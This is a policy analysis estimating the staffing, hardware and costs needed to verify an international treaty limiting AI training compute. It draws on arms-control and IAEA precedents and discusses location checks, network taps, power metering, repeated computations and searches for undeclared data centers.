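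They also had an X-ray machine for the railcars. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put its cost at roughly $40 million, including development.

A data center would be harder to guard than the Votkinsk missile factory in one respect, because a person can carry an AI chip out in a bag. But one missing chip matters far less than one missing missile. The Votkinsk inspectors also never had to work out what the factory's machines were doing, so their experience helps estimate the cost of guarding an exit, but not the cost of judging whether the chips inside are training a banned model.

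*Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (Trembley, 1990) describes a team of five military officers and about 23 contractors. Some of their work had little to do with missiles. Each new group of inspectors brought 6,000 to 8,000 pounds of food and supplies because local shops could supply little besides bread and a few vegetables. The technicians also had to repair the stoves, refrigerators and ice machine, which broke down more often than the monitoring equipment.

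The team changed about every three weeks, so the total staff was larger than 30. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that the government paid people for twice as long as they spent on site, to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. That implies about 60 people on the payroll for 30 at the factory. According to Trembley, early planners considered training as many as 400 people for up to six sites, or about 67 per site.

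The table compares two posts per site with a team the size of the one at Votkinsk, taken as 60 people on the payroll. The numbers of sites come from the extrapolation earlier in this report, except for 300, which is an invented example.

| Sites covered | Number of sites | Share of world computing power | Inspectors with two posts per site | Staff with Votkinsk-sized teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
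| At least 100,000 H100-equivalents | 60 | 51% | 630 | 3,600 |
| Invented example | 300 | not applicable | 3,150 | 18,000 |
| At least 10,000 | 360 | 74% | 3,780 | 21,600 |
| All chips, after consolidation | 460 | nearly all | 4,830 | 27,600 |
| At least 1,000 | 2,200 | 88% | 23,100 | 132,000 |
| At least 16 | 54,000 | nearly all | 567,000 | 3.2 million |

Keeping inspectors on site permanently is plausible for a few hundred sites but impossible for tens of thousands. A treaty that had a low declaration threshold and relied on round-the-clock inspectors would therefore have to make owners move their chips into shared facilities first.

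### What Votkinsk cost

In 1990, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States had spent $45 million to $50 million setting up the Votkinsk post and would spend $10 million to $20 million a year running it. US consumer prices are now about two and a half times as high, so the running cost would be $25 million to $50 million a year today.

The true cost was probably lower. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) reports a later estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The office put the annual US cost of both posts, Votkinsk and Magna, at $12.4 million in 1989 dollars. The Congressional Budget Office had expected $30 million to $50 million. If Votkinsk made up the same share of both estimates, it cost $4 million to $5 million a year, or about $11 million to $13 million in today's dollars. This leaves out some costs, including military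 staff pay.

At these rates, 300 posts like Votkinsk would cost between $3 billion and $15 billion a year. Most AI data centers would be much cheaper to staff, because inspectors could live and buy supplies in a nearby city. Staffing a remote site in Inner Mongolia might cost closer to what Votkinsk did.

The host also has to pay for staff. Soviet inspectors at Magna needed translators and guards, as well as escorts whenever they left their quarters. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each three-week rotation took 50 to 60 Americans, or nearly two for every inspector. At the same ratio, 3,150 inspectors would need 5,250 to 6,300 escorts and other staff, and national governments or companies would pay for them rather than the verification body.

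Governments came to doubt that continuous monitoring was worth the money. The two posts cost about ten times as much each year as all the short-notice inspections the United States carried out under the same treaty, and Krass writes that continuous monitoring fell from favor in later agreements. For instance, when states destroyed tanks under a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, inspectors had the right to watch the whole process, but they found it was enough to record the serial numbers beforehand and look at the pieces afterward.

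The same approach would work for verifying the destruction of old AI chips, but not for monitoring chips that are still running, because a training run leaves no physical remains for inspectors to count.

### What would inspectors learn that they shouldn't?

A company's code and trained models may be worth billions of dollars, and governments may regard them as military secrets. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures, this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They therefore consider it a major drawback that checking logs by repeating jobs requires access to the code.

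AI Frontiers replies that there is little secrecy left to protect, because employees move between companies and share discoveries internally, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. On this view, letting Chinese inspectors read an American company's code would change little.

This is the weakest part of the proposal. Stealing secrets takes time, may fail and often yields only part of what the thief wants, whereas read-only access to everything would be immediate and legal. The loss would matter less while the treaty held, because the rival couldn't use what it learned for a banned training run, but the rival would still have the knowledge if the treaty collapsed.

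Arms control treaties have dealt with this by restricting what inspectors see. The Congressional Budget Office describes inspections of suspicious sites in which the host might have 24 hours to cover sensitive equipment. The host might also be able to refuse entry, but would then probably have to address the suspicion another way, such as by releasing detailed production records. The designers of the X-ray machine at Votkinsk tried to make it distinguish the two missiles without revealing how the permitted one worked, but the Soviets still worried that it would.

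An AI treaty could keep most of its inspectors away from software, since they can read meters, check serial numbers and watch gates without it. A smaller group could read code in a secure room on the company's premises and take away only a written conclusion. This would limit the loss of secrets but not prevent it, because the inspectors would remember what they had read.

Protecting unrelated secrets can cost more than the inspections. The United States reportedly spent about $100 million to make communications around the Magna factory more secure, because it feared the Soviet inspectors would listen in. That was at least twice what it spent setting up its own post at Votkinsk.

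### Inspectors from the rival state

Whole-lab inspection would use American and Chinese government inspectors instead of an international staff, as most treaties between two countries have. Each government would trust its own inspectors' findings and have a strong motive to search thoroughly. It could also take inspectors from its armed forces and agencies without waiting for a new organization to hire them.

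The arrangement makes the problem of secrets worse, though, because the inspectors reading the code work for the government most interested in copying it. China would also need to send far more inspectors than it received, because most of the known large AI data centers are in the United States. At Votkinsk and Magna, by contrast, each side monitored one factory. Other countries with AI data centers would need a separate arrangement.

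A mixed system might suit both sides better. International inspectors could guard the gates, while a few specialists from the rival state reviewed software at the leading companies. But each government would then have to trust international inspectors to report whether any chips had left.

AI Frontiers suggests that if a government refuses all access, a rival could slow that government's AI development through export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of chip suppliers. Threatening these measures might persuade a government to admit inspectors, but it could also start the kind of conflict the treaty is supposed to prevent.

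### How quickly could the body hire thousands of people?

The Votkinsk post opened quickly. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, it took effect on June 1, 1988, and the first 24 Americans arrived on July 2. In July and August, American teams also visited all 133 declared Soviet bases. The new agency that ran these inspections had a budget of $19.9 million in its first year and more than $50 million in its second, according to Trembley.

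The On-Site Inspection Agency had advantages that an AI inspectorate would lack. Its staff came from the four military services, and contractors filled most of the jobs at Votkinsk because the Joint Chiefs of Staff didn't want to train soldiers for such specialized work. Even so, GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) concluded that governments need to recruit trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and need money for this before ratification. A legislature may be reluctant to pay for inspectors under a treaty it hasn't approved.

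Hiring 3,150 inspectors over two years would mean hiring about 130 each month, nearly 12 times the number who took the IAEA's introductory course in all of 2024. If the body limited employment to seven years, as the OPCW does, it would also have to replace at least 450 inspectors every year.

MIRI's timetable allows much less than two years, because monitoring of the largest clusters starts on the first day. Staffing two posts at each of the estimated 360 sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 3,780 people, and national governments would have to lend nearly all of them. Data center technicians could probably learn within weeks to check serial numbers and seals, but engineers who can judge training code would be harder to find.

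The body could start with the largest sites. With 630 inspectors, it could keep two people on duty at each of the 60 sites that hold about half of the world's AI computing power. The next 300 sites would need another 3,150 inspectors but hold only 23% of the computing power, so the body might have to rely on visits, seals and ordinary cameras there for the first year or two. This would leave a serious gap under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because even the smallest of these sites could exceed it within days. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, these sites would need months or years, so the body would have more time to hire the remaining inspectors.

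## How far could monitoring hardware replace site visits, and at what price?

Monitoring hardware could do most of the judging of what chips are computing, a job that might otherwise take about 1,750 engineers reading companies' code. It would reduce the need for guards much less, because the devices need guarding too. At the price one designer hopes for, installing it at the roughly 360 sites that have at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.6 billion a year. That is roughly twice the cost of the inspectors and engineers it would replace, so the better reason to use the hardware is to protect companies' secrets.

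Two reports from July 2025 cover the options most fully. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers, each of which could verify compliance on its own if states built it completely. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. The other three depend on hardware: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

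These layers are meant for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The findings therefore apply better to a treaty with a higher limit than to that draft.

Harack, Trager and colleagues make harsher assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of speed, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses. If they are right about small data centers, the treaty would need monitoring hardware at thousands of sites instead of hundreds.

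### Timing a chip's answer

A location check estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 km away. Repeating the check from servers in several cities narrows down the area. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer unless someone has copied its key.

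Every millisecond of delay in the network or the chip adds 100 km of uncertainty about the chip's location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in. That helps with export controls, but a treaty inspector needs to know which building a chip is in. A chip that moved from a declared data center in Texas to a hidden one nearby would probably still pass the location check.

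Location checks could replace visits to see whether a small owner's chips have gone abroad. IAPS estimated that such a system might cost under $1 million over several years. At the IAEA's average of about $59,000 per visit, avoiding 17 visits would cover that cost.

But a broken chip stops reporting, just as a hidden one does. At the failure rates CNAS used, 0.65% to 5%, between 234,000 and 1.8 million of today's 36 million chips would break each year. Inspectors couldn't visit every chip that stopped reporting, so operators would have to keep the broken ones and inspectors would examine a sample.

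### Security features inside the chips

Many chips already check their own software. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts the data the chip is working on and produces a signed statement of which program the chip has loaded. A treaty could require approved software that also logs what each chip does, and verifiers could analyze the logs without seeing the model or its training data.

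Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It would eliminate the need for most visits to examine computations. But it still has unsolved technical problems, and states would have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, replacing the world's entire stock would cost $1.1 trillion.

Waiting for old chips to become a small minority would be far cheaper. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But new designs take years to reach the market, and a treaty that restricted chip production would slow the turnover.

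Getting both sides to trust the monitoring chips would be harder than buying them. China would have to trust logs from chips that American companies designed, and the United States would have to trust logs from Huawei's. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites research in which a hidden flaw added during manufacturing was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The paper adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

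Inspectors would therefore have the new task of taking random chips to a laboratory to compare their circuits with the approved design. If 1% of a batch had altered circuits, a sample of 229 chips would have a 90% chance of including an altered one. If the examination destroyed the chips, testing each batch would cost about $7 million in chips alone, and the laboratory might still miss the alteration.

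### Taps on the cables

Cankaya would leave the AI chips as they are and watch what goes in and out of them. He calls his design a draft and asks experts to find its mistakes, but it is specific enough to show where people would still be necessary. It works as follows:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries requests and answers to and from a group of servers. Splitters contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them.
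2. A simple device, the tap, turns the copied traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and a list of what each part of the traffic was for.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data center.
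5. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules. They report only the result.

The operator can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked, because the changed records wouldn't match the old hashes. The operator also sees everything the verifier's devices send out, so it can check that they aren't leaking secrets.

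The design would spare inspectors from reading code, but Cankaya expects it to need continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the people who enter, the equipment they touch and the wiring of the taps. Cameras could do part of this monitoring, but he doesn't say how much would need guards. Inspectors would also check a random sample of splitters, sensors and seals.

Verifiers can also use power meters and other sensors to look for hidden work. They repeat a sample of the declared jobs, estimate how much electricity all the declared jobs should have used, and compare that estimate with the meter readings. Baker and colleagues list the estimate as an open problem, because verifiers would have to know how efficiently an operator could have run each job.

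A meter error of 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide 5,000 of them. Those chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them more than six years. Meters may therefore be accurate enough to enforce a high limit on training compute but nearly useless for enforcing a low one.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Taps and sensors depend on someone being able to repeat a computation on machines that each side trusts. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified, where they could run checks without revealing the underlying data. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Cankaya would put each side's machines together in a room at the operator's site and release a result only if their outputs matched.

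A central data center would need only one set of guards, but operators would have to send it their confidential data, probably encrypted. If the data stayed in secure rooms at each site instead, inspectors would have to protect hundreds of rooms. Cankaya rules out letting confidential data leave the building, even encrypted, and some governments would probably do the same.

The sampling formula gives about 2.6 million checks a year for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If each check repeats one hour of a job that ran on 100 chips, the checks would use 0.08% of the world's AI computing power, or 0.8% if the jobs ran on 1,000 chips. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require a thousandth as much computing power.

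Chips round numbers as they calculate, so repeating a computation to check it can give a slightly different answer if the additions happen in a different order. Operators can force a fixed order, but if that slowed all their chips by 5%, they would lose many times more computing power than the checks would use.

Every unexplained mismatch also needs an investigation. If one check in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons, investigators would have 2,600 cases a year, nearly as many as the IAEA's annual visits; at one in 100,000, they would have 26. Cankaya worries that a cheater could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, and that a verifier who treated every malfunction as cheating would destroy the agreement. He wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them.

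| Option | Visits it could remove | Visits it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Trips to see whether chips have left a country | Examining chips that stop answering |
| Features inside chips | Most reviews of code and logs | Collecting random chips for laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Most reviews of code and logs | Installation, repairs, checks of wiring and seals |
| Power and other sensors | Meter readings and some routine visits | Installation, calibration, repairs |
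| Repeated computations | Most remaining code reviews | Guarding the trusted machines, investigating mismatches |

None of these options would find chips at a site that nobody has declared.

### What is ready in late 2026?

States couldn't yet rely on monitoring hardware against a determined rival. Baker and colleagues expected that a state could evade the hardware layers of verification until research made substantial progress, while the layers that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't verify compliance with rules about data center computations in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort.

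Engineers have since started building monitoring hardware. The hardware company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the rack's computations. It is also working on power measurements and ways to prove that operators have erased a rack's memory. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team decides how to attack the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

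Independent testing matters because a developer has little reason to look for an attack that would defeat its own device. But testing a few racks reveals little about how the equipment would perform in a data center with a thousand of them, where an intelligence service might spend years using a copy of the system to prepare an attack.

The field is also small. Just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* argues that governments probably won't slow down just because verification is possible, but that having the tools ready could matter enormously if they later decide to slow down in a hurry. Amodo reports that on July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing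 automated AI development.

Published estimates of development time range from months to five years, partly because researchers are considering different systems. Cankaya wants to use existing parts that operators could install within weeks or months, and accepts that people or cameras would have to protect them. Harack and colleagues want a system that could cover small data centers and secret military work. A budget could reasonably assume that inspectors would work without the new devices for at least the first two years.

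### Would it be enough to rule out training?

Researchers disagree about whether to verify training itself or to start with the easier task of checking that certain chips only run approved models (inference) and don't train new ones.

Blocking training while still letting models answer questions looks easier because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of connections between racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. It estimates that Google's racks received about 20 kilobytes of text per second in late 2025, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes per second.

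Sending an update to a trillion-parameter model, with one byte per parameter, would take 2.5 seconds at the first speed and 116 days at the limit. Inspectors could enforce the limit by having operators remove the fast cables and attach simple devices to the slow ones. The author thinks governments could do this securely with a year's notice.

He doubts that it would be enough. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training favors the attempts that score well. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use, so slow connections might barely hinder this kind of training. He would be confident only if verifiers also achieved at least one of three things:

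- Showing that approved work accounts for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory.
- Erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, then reloading only approved models.
- Repeating enough outputs, precisely enough, that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything else.

Prototypes fell well short of the last two. They left about 1% of the output traffic unexplained, 100 times too much, and one early attempt to erase a rack's memory took around 24 hours. The author first concluded that nobody knew whether such measures were feasible at short notice, but later added that they probably were and that he expected prototypes of some within months. He still thinks they might stop working if AI systems rapidly invented new training methods.

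According to a reply published with *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, it makes sense for practical reasons to verify inference first and audit finished models afterward, until tools for verifying training are ready. Cankaya's own design is more ambitious. He wants evidence that identifies every computation, because he doesn't think totals such as the amount of training would stop a state that was cheating secretly. The same evidence could show whether someone was using an approved model for a banned purpose.

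Amodo lists the absence of training and the use of agreed training code as examples of claims verifiers might check. It takes no side, and asks governments and companies which claims matter most.

Inference-only checks solve part of the problem for a treaty that caps training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers would still need somewhere to train. States could confine training to a few sites and station inspectors there. With 20 training sites and ten posts at each, for example, the body would need about 1,050 people on rotation, and the other 340 large sites could rely more on devices. But the 95% standard would be too loose for the draft's limit, since it could leave 5,000 chips unexplained at a site with 100,000.

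### The verification scheme in Plan A

The most ambitious proposal that relies on these tools is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips and keep them at audited data centers called whitesites. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop. The plan would combine slower connections between racks with memory wipes, network taps and repeated computations, so it depends on several tools that are still prototypes.

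If 1.5% of today's chips escaped tracking, they would amount to about 540,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 22 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much China could hide is similar. A reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes it as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforced its policies competently.

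The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. That would be at most 1.4% of the total only if the world had more than 100 million H100-equivalents, about three times today's stock. Under the plan, the number of chips is expected to keep growing, so many more racks would need monitoring hardware than under a treaty signed now.

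It also assumes that developers could not assemble untrackable computing power for about ten years. Harack and colleagues suggest that monitoring equipment might take five years to develop, which would use up half of that time.

### The price, part by part

A complete system seems to have no published price, so the estimate below combines a few published figures with assumptions. It covers the 360 sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents each. These sites hold an estimated 26.6 million H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $830 billion at 2025 prices. At roughly 100 H100-equivalents per rack, the hardware fills 266,000 racks.

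Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for research and development on mechanisms such as location checks, devices that limit data speeds and tamper-resistant enclosures. That would pay for prototypes, but not for equipment that has to withstand foreign intelligence services. Employing 500 engineers for two years would cost about $550 million, assuming each earns $500,000 a year and benefits, equipment and overhead bring the full annual cost per engineer to about $547,000. Governments would probably pay most of this, since companies would have few customers before a treaty existed.

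Cankaya thinks monitoring devices would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. These percentages are targets, not supplier quotes. For 360 sites, 1% of the chips' price is $8.3 billion, or about $31,000 per rack, and 10% is $83 billion. Newer chips cost less per unit of computing power, which would lower both figures by about a third. Chip owners would presumably pay for the devices as a condition of operating.

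If installing the monitoring hardware took two people one day per rack, the work would take 2,660 people a full year and cost about $490 million. To finish in three months, the body would need more than 10,000 people. Operators could lend technicians, but inspectors would have to watch them while the body was trying to hire its permanent staff.

If 5% of the monitoring devices failed each year, each site would need a repair about every ten days. At two person-days per repair, that is 26,600 person-days a year, more than the 14,777 days IAEA nuclear inspectors spent in the field in 2024. Technicians living near large clusters could do the repairs without much travel. Replacing the failed devices would cost another $420 million a year.

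Setting aside 0.1% of the chips to repeat computations in a trusted data center would take 26,600 H100-equivalents, worth $830 million. The building would need about 25 MW of power and cost $300 million, using Epoch AI's figure for construction. The treaty's members could share this cost. If operators insisted on separate rooms at every site, the chips would cost about the same, but the rooms would need many more guards.

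The table spreads one-time costs over five years. It assumes that the monitoring devices cost 1% as much as the chips and that four inspectors visit each site once a year for three days to check seals.

| Part | One-time cost | Cost per year | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $0.5bn | $0.11bn | Governments |
| Devices | $8.3bn | $1.7bn | Chip owners |
| Installation | $0.5bn | $0.10bn | Verification body |
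| Replacement devices | none | $0.42bn | Chip owners |
| Repair staff and seal checks | none | $0.04bn | Verification body |
| Trusted data center and its guards | $1.1bn | $0.24bn | Treaty members |
| Total | $10.5bn | $2.6bn | |

At 10% of the chips' price, the total would be about $21 billion a year. The devices account for most of the cost in both cases, and their price is the least well-supported figure. The table also leaves out any loss of speed from making computations repeatable.

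### When would the hardware pay for itself?

Simple equipment could pay for itself quickly. Suppose cameras, seals and power meters allowed inspectors to visit a site once a year instead of four times. If each visit took four inspectors three days, that would save 36 inspector-days a year, or about $155,000 at the IAEA's cost for an extra inspector-day. Over five years, the verification body could spend up to $770,000 per site on equipment and upkeep and still break even.

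Equipment that checks computations saves money only if it costs less than the staff it replaces. Without it, two posts at each of the 360 sites and 1,750 software reviewers would cost about $1.65 billion a year. If taps and cameras let the body keep just one post per site and 200 engineers to investigate mismatches, it would save $1.2 billion a year, less than half of what the hardware costs.

The devices would break even only if they cost no more than about $10,600 per rack, or a third of 1% of the chips' price. If states also trusted cameras to watch the gates, the break-even price would rise to about $16,000. Host governments would also need fewer escorts. If each escort costs as much as an inspector, including those savings would close nearly half of the gap.

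The savings depend heavily on the estimate of 1,750 reviewers, which is based on invented workloads. If AI tools could do most of the reviewing, and 220 people were enough without any taps, the hardware would save only about $360 million a year. The other parts of the system cost $490 million, so the system would cost more than it saved even if the devices were free.

Using fewer taps would lower the cost. Cankaya leaves the two sides to negotiate how many servers each tap covers. If a single device could handle the traffic, one $31,000 tap for every ten racks would cost $3,100 per rack, well below the break-even price. But 1,000 H100-equivalents behind one tap could reach the draft treaty's limit in 12 days without exchanging data with the rest of the site, so the cheaper arrangement suits a treaty with a higher limit.

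The verification body's members would save more than they spent, because chip owners would pay for most of the hardware. The members would spend about $490 million a year on their parts of the system and save $1.2 billion on staff. The owners would pay the other $2.1 billion, which is about 1.3% of the yearly cost of their chips when that cost is spread over five years. They might accept that to keep a rival's inspectors from reading their code, but they would be much harder to persuade at 10%.

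## How many analysts would be needed to examine records and look for undeclared sites?

Monitoring hardware covers only chips that the verification body already knows about. Finding other chips is mostly office work, as is checking states' chip registers against sales records. With about 460 declared sites, this work might take around 210 analysts, plus 20 to 170 people to audit how companies use their chips. These figures depend on guesses about workload, because there seems to be no published count of the IAEA's analysts or estimate for an AI treaty.

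### A yearly judgment on each country

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs. The evidence comes from three sources:

- The state itself, which reports its nuclear material and facilities.
- The IAEA's own work, such as inspections.
- Everything else, including news reports, scientific papers, satellite images and information that one state volunteers about another.

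Analysts compare each country's declaration with what inspectors measured and with records that the country doesn't control, and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with both. Baker gives the example of Syria, which had bought large quantities of the mineral barite. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid.

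Inspectors and analysts do this work together. According to the IAEA's 2025 report on safeguards, a group of agency staff with different expertise evaluates each country. The group works out every way the country could obtain weapons material and how long each would take. The results determine which places inspectors visit most often.

An AI body could ask similar questions about chips, but it would have much less time. The IAEA calls a route "near term" if it takes two years or less, while a country with 390 undeclared H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. A yearly judgment might therefore come 11 months too late. Analysts would probably have to update their conclusions at least every 90 days, when states update their chip registers.

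In 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit nearly any location at short notice. The IAEA was still evaluating whether 61 of them had undeclared nuclear activities, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

### How many IAEA staff are analysts?

Almost 850 people work on safeguards, according to an IAEA brochure, and more than 275 of them are inspectors. (The earlier estimate of about 1,000 verification staff, based on budget shares, was therefore somewhat high.) The other 575 or so include technicians, laboratory staff, programmers and managers as well as analysts.

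The analysts have several specialties. The contents list of the planning document *DIS Programme* shows separate projects for satellite images, information analysis, environmental samples, statistics and state declarations. If between a quarter and half of the 575 are analysts, the IAEA has 140 to 290 of them. That is one analyst for every one or two inspectors, or about 0.8 to 1.5 for each of the 190 states under safeguards. Even if all 575 were analysts, there would be only about two per inspector and three per state.

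These ratios give very different answers for an AI treaty. Only 32 countries host data centers suitable for advanced AI, so the ratio of analysts per state implies 24 to 48 analysts. If 270 to 340 inspectors visited 300 sites every quarter, the ratio of analysts per inspector would imply 140 to 360. If 3,150 inspectors were stationed at the sites permanently, the same ratio would imply 1,650 to 3,300. That makes little sense, because guarding gates around the clock wouldn't create ten times as many records to read. Estimating the number of analysts from the tasks they would do is more useful, although the workload for each task has to be guessed.

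### Matching chips with paperwork

If 460 sites update their registers four times a year and an analyst spends a day on each update, the work takes nine analysts, each working 208 days a year after leave and training. Reviewing updates from 54,000 small sites would take 130 analysts, even at one hour per update.

Software could compare the serial numbers with chipmakers' sales records, leaving analysts to explain the mismatches. Most would have innocent causes, such as a chip replaced under warranty or a mistyped number. But a smuggler would want missing chips to look like one of these cases.

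If the world's 36 million H100-equivalents were all single chips, one in 1,000 caused a mismatch each year, and each mismatch took two hours to resolve, the work would require 43 analysts. If one in 100 caused a mismatch, it would require 430. Requiring every manufacturer and owner to report in the same electronic format might therefore save more staff than any improvement in analysis. The IAEA still receives some declarations on paper, and it has only recently introduced software to reduce the typing.

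Analysts could also check whether a company's spending fits its declared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing the company's payments and asking whether the claimed work is plausible. For example, a large AI company would arouse suspicion if it said it had used $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. A company can forge accounts, but the more employees who know about the forgery, the more likely one of them is to report it.

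### Searching for places nobody has declared

A hidden data center needs chips, power, cooling and people, and each can leave evidence. Baker suggests combining satellite images with records of who buys equipment to build and run data centers. Analysts could also ask electricity companies about large new connections, although a government hiding a site could falsify the answers.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a state could put a data center underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of building. But these precautions create other risks. For example, few companies have experience with underwater data centers, and if the state hired one, the company's employees could report the project.

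An AI project can have many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a secret project could use a small, closely watched team, and such projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

The IAEA has automated much of its search of public information. Krawec describes a database that collects news, social media posts, scientific papers and government documents twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items and correct the labels, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

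Krawec considers a similar database for AI one of the easiest tools to copy, because independent researchers could build it without permission from states or companies. Epoch AI's public list, which draws on open sources, already covers just under half of the world's AI computing capacity. However, most of the listed sites' owners were not trying to hide them, so open sources would presumably reveal a smaller share of sites that a government was hiding.

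The body could search in stages. Suppose software flags 5,000 places a year in satellite images, power data and purchase records, and an analyst spends a day on each. If 250 of them need another ten days each, the search takes 36 analysts. If one in ten of the 250 still looks suspicious, inspectors have 25 places to visit a year.

### Tips from intelligence agencies

The IAEA's history suggests that its own analysts might not find the most important sites. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found that its ordinary procedures were not the main reason for the investigation in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War.

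Four countries are a small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from countries without an Additional Protocol in force, where the IAEA had less information and weaker rights of access. It can also be hard to tell who found a site. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with revealing Iran's first two secret facilities, but some analysts argue that US intelligence had already told the IAEA about them. Still, the experts Baker cites agree that intelligence agencies play an irreplaceable role, and he found none who disagreed.

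An AI body that relied entirely on tips would need only five analysts if it received 100 tips a year and spent ten days checking each. If it also searched 5,000 places itself, it would need 41. A body that refused tips might want to search more widely. With 20,000 flagged places, and the same share needing more work, it would need 144 analysts. It might still find less than the five-person team, because it would have no information from spies or intercepted messages.

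Much of the saving from tips therefore comes from shifting costs to national agencies, which already have the satellites and informants. Baker and colleagues advise against letting an international body do its own spying, because that would expose states to a new intelligence risk.

Some states would have good reasons to distrust tips from intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency can share forged documents, pass on only what suits its government, or use a tip to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory. It may also refuse to explain how it knows something, to protect its source, so the accused state can dismiss the tip as disinformation. The IAEA says that a very small part of its information comes from third parties, and that it validates this part and compares it with other evidence.

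Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on rivals to watch each other. In a treaty that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to look for the other's violations. This would be less reassuring if both governments preferred to overlook the same violation, or if neither cared enough to search a smaller country. The body's own analysts would matter most in those cases, even if they rarely found a site before the major powers did.

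### Auditing how companies use their computing power

A company can declare all its chips but misreport how it uses them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the proposal.

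The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using hidden ones. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks, unless it shuts the chips down completely. He also wants to limit research, because delaying only large training runs would let companies accumulate better methods and then advance suddenly when training resumed.

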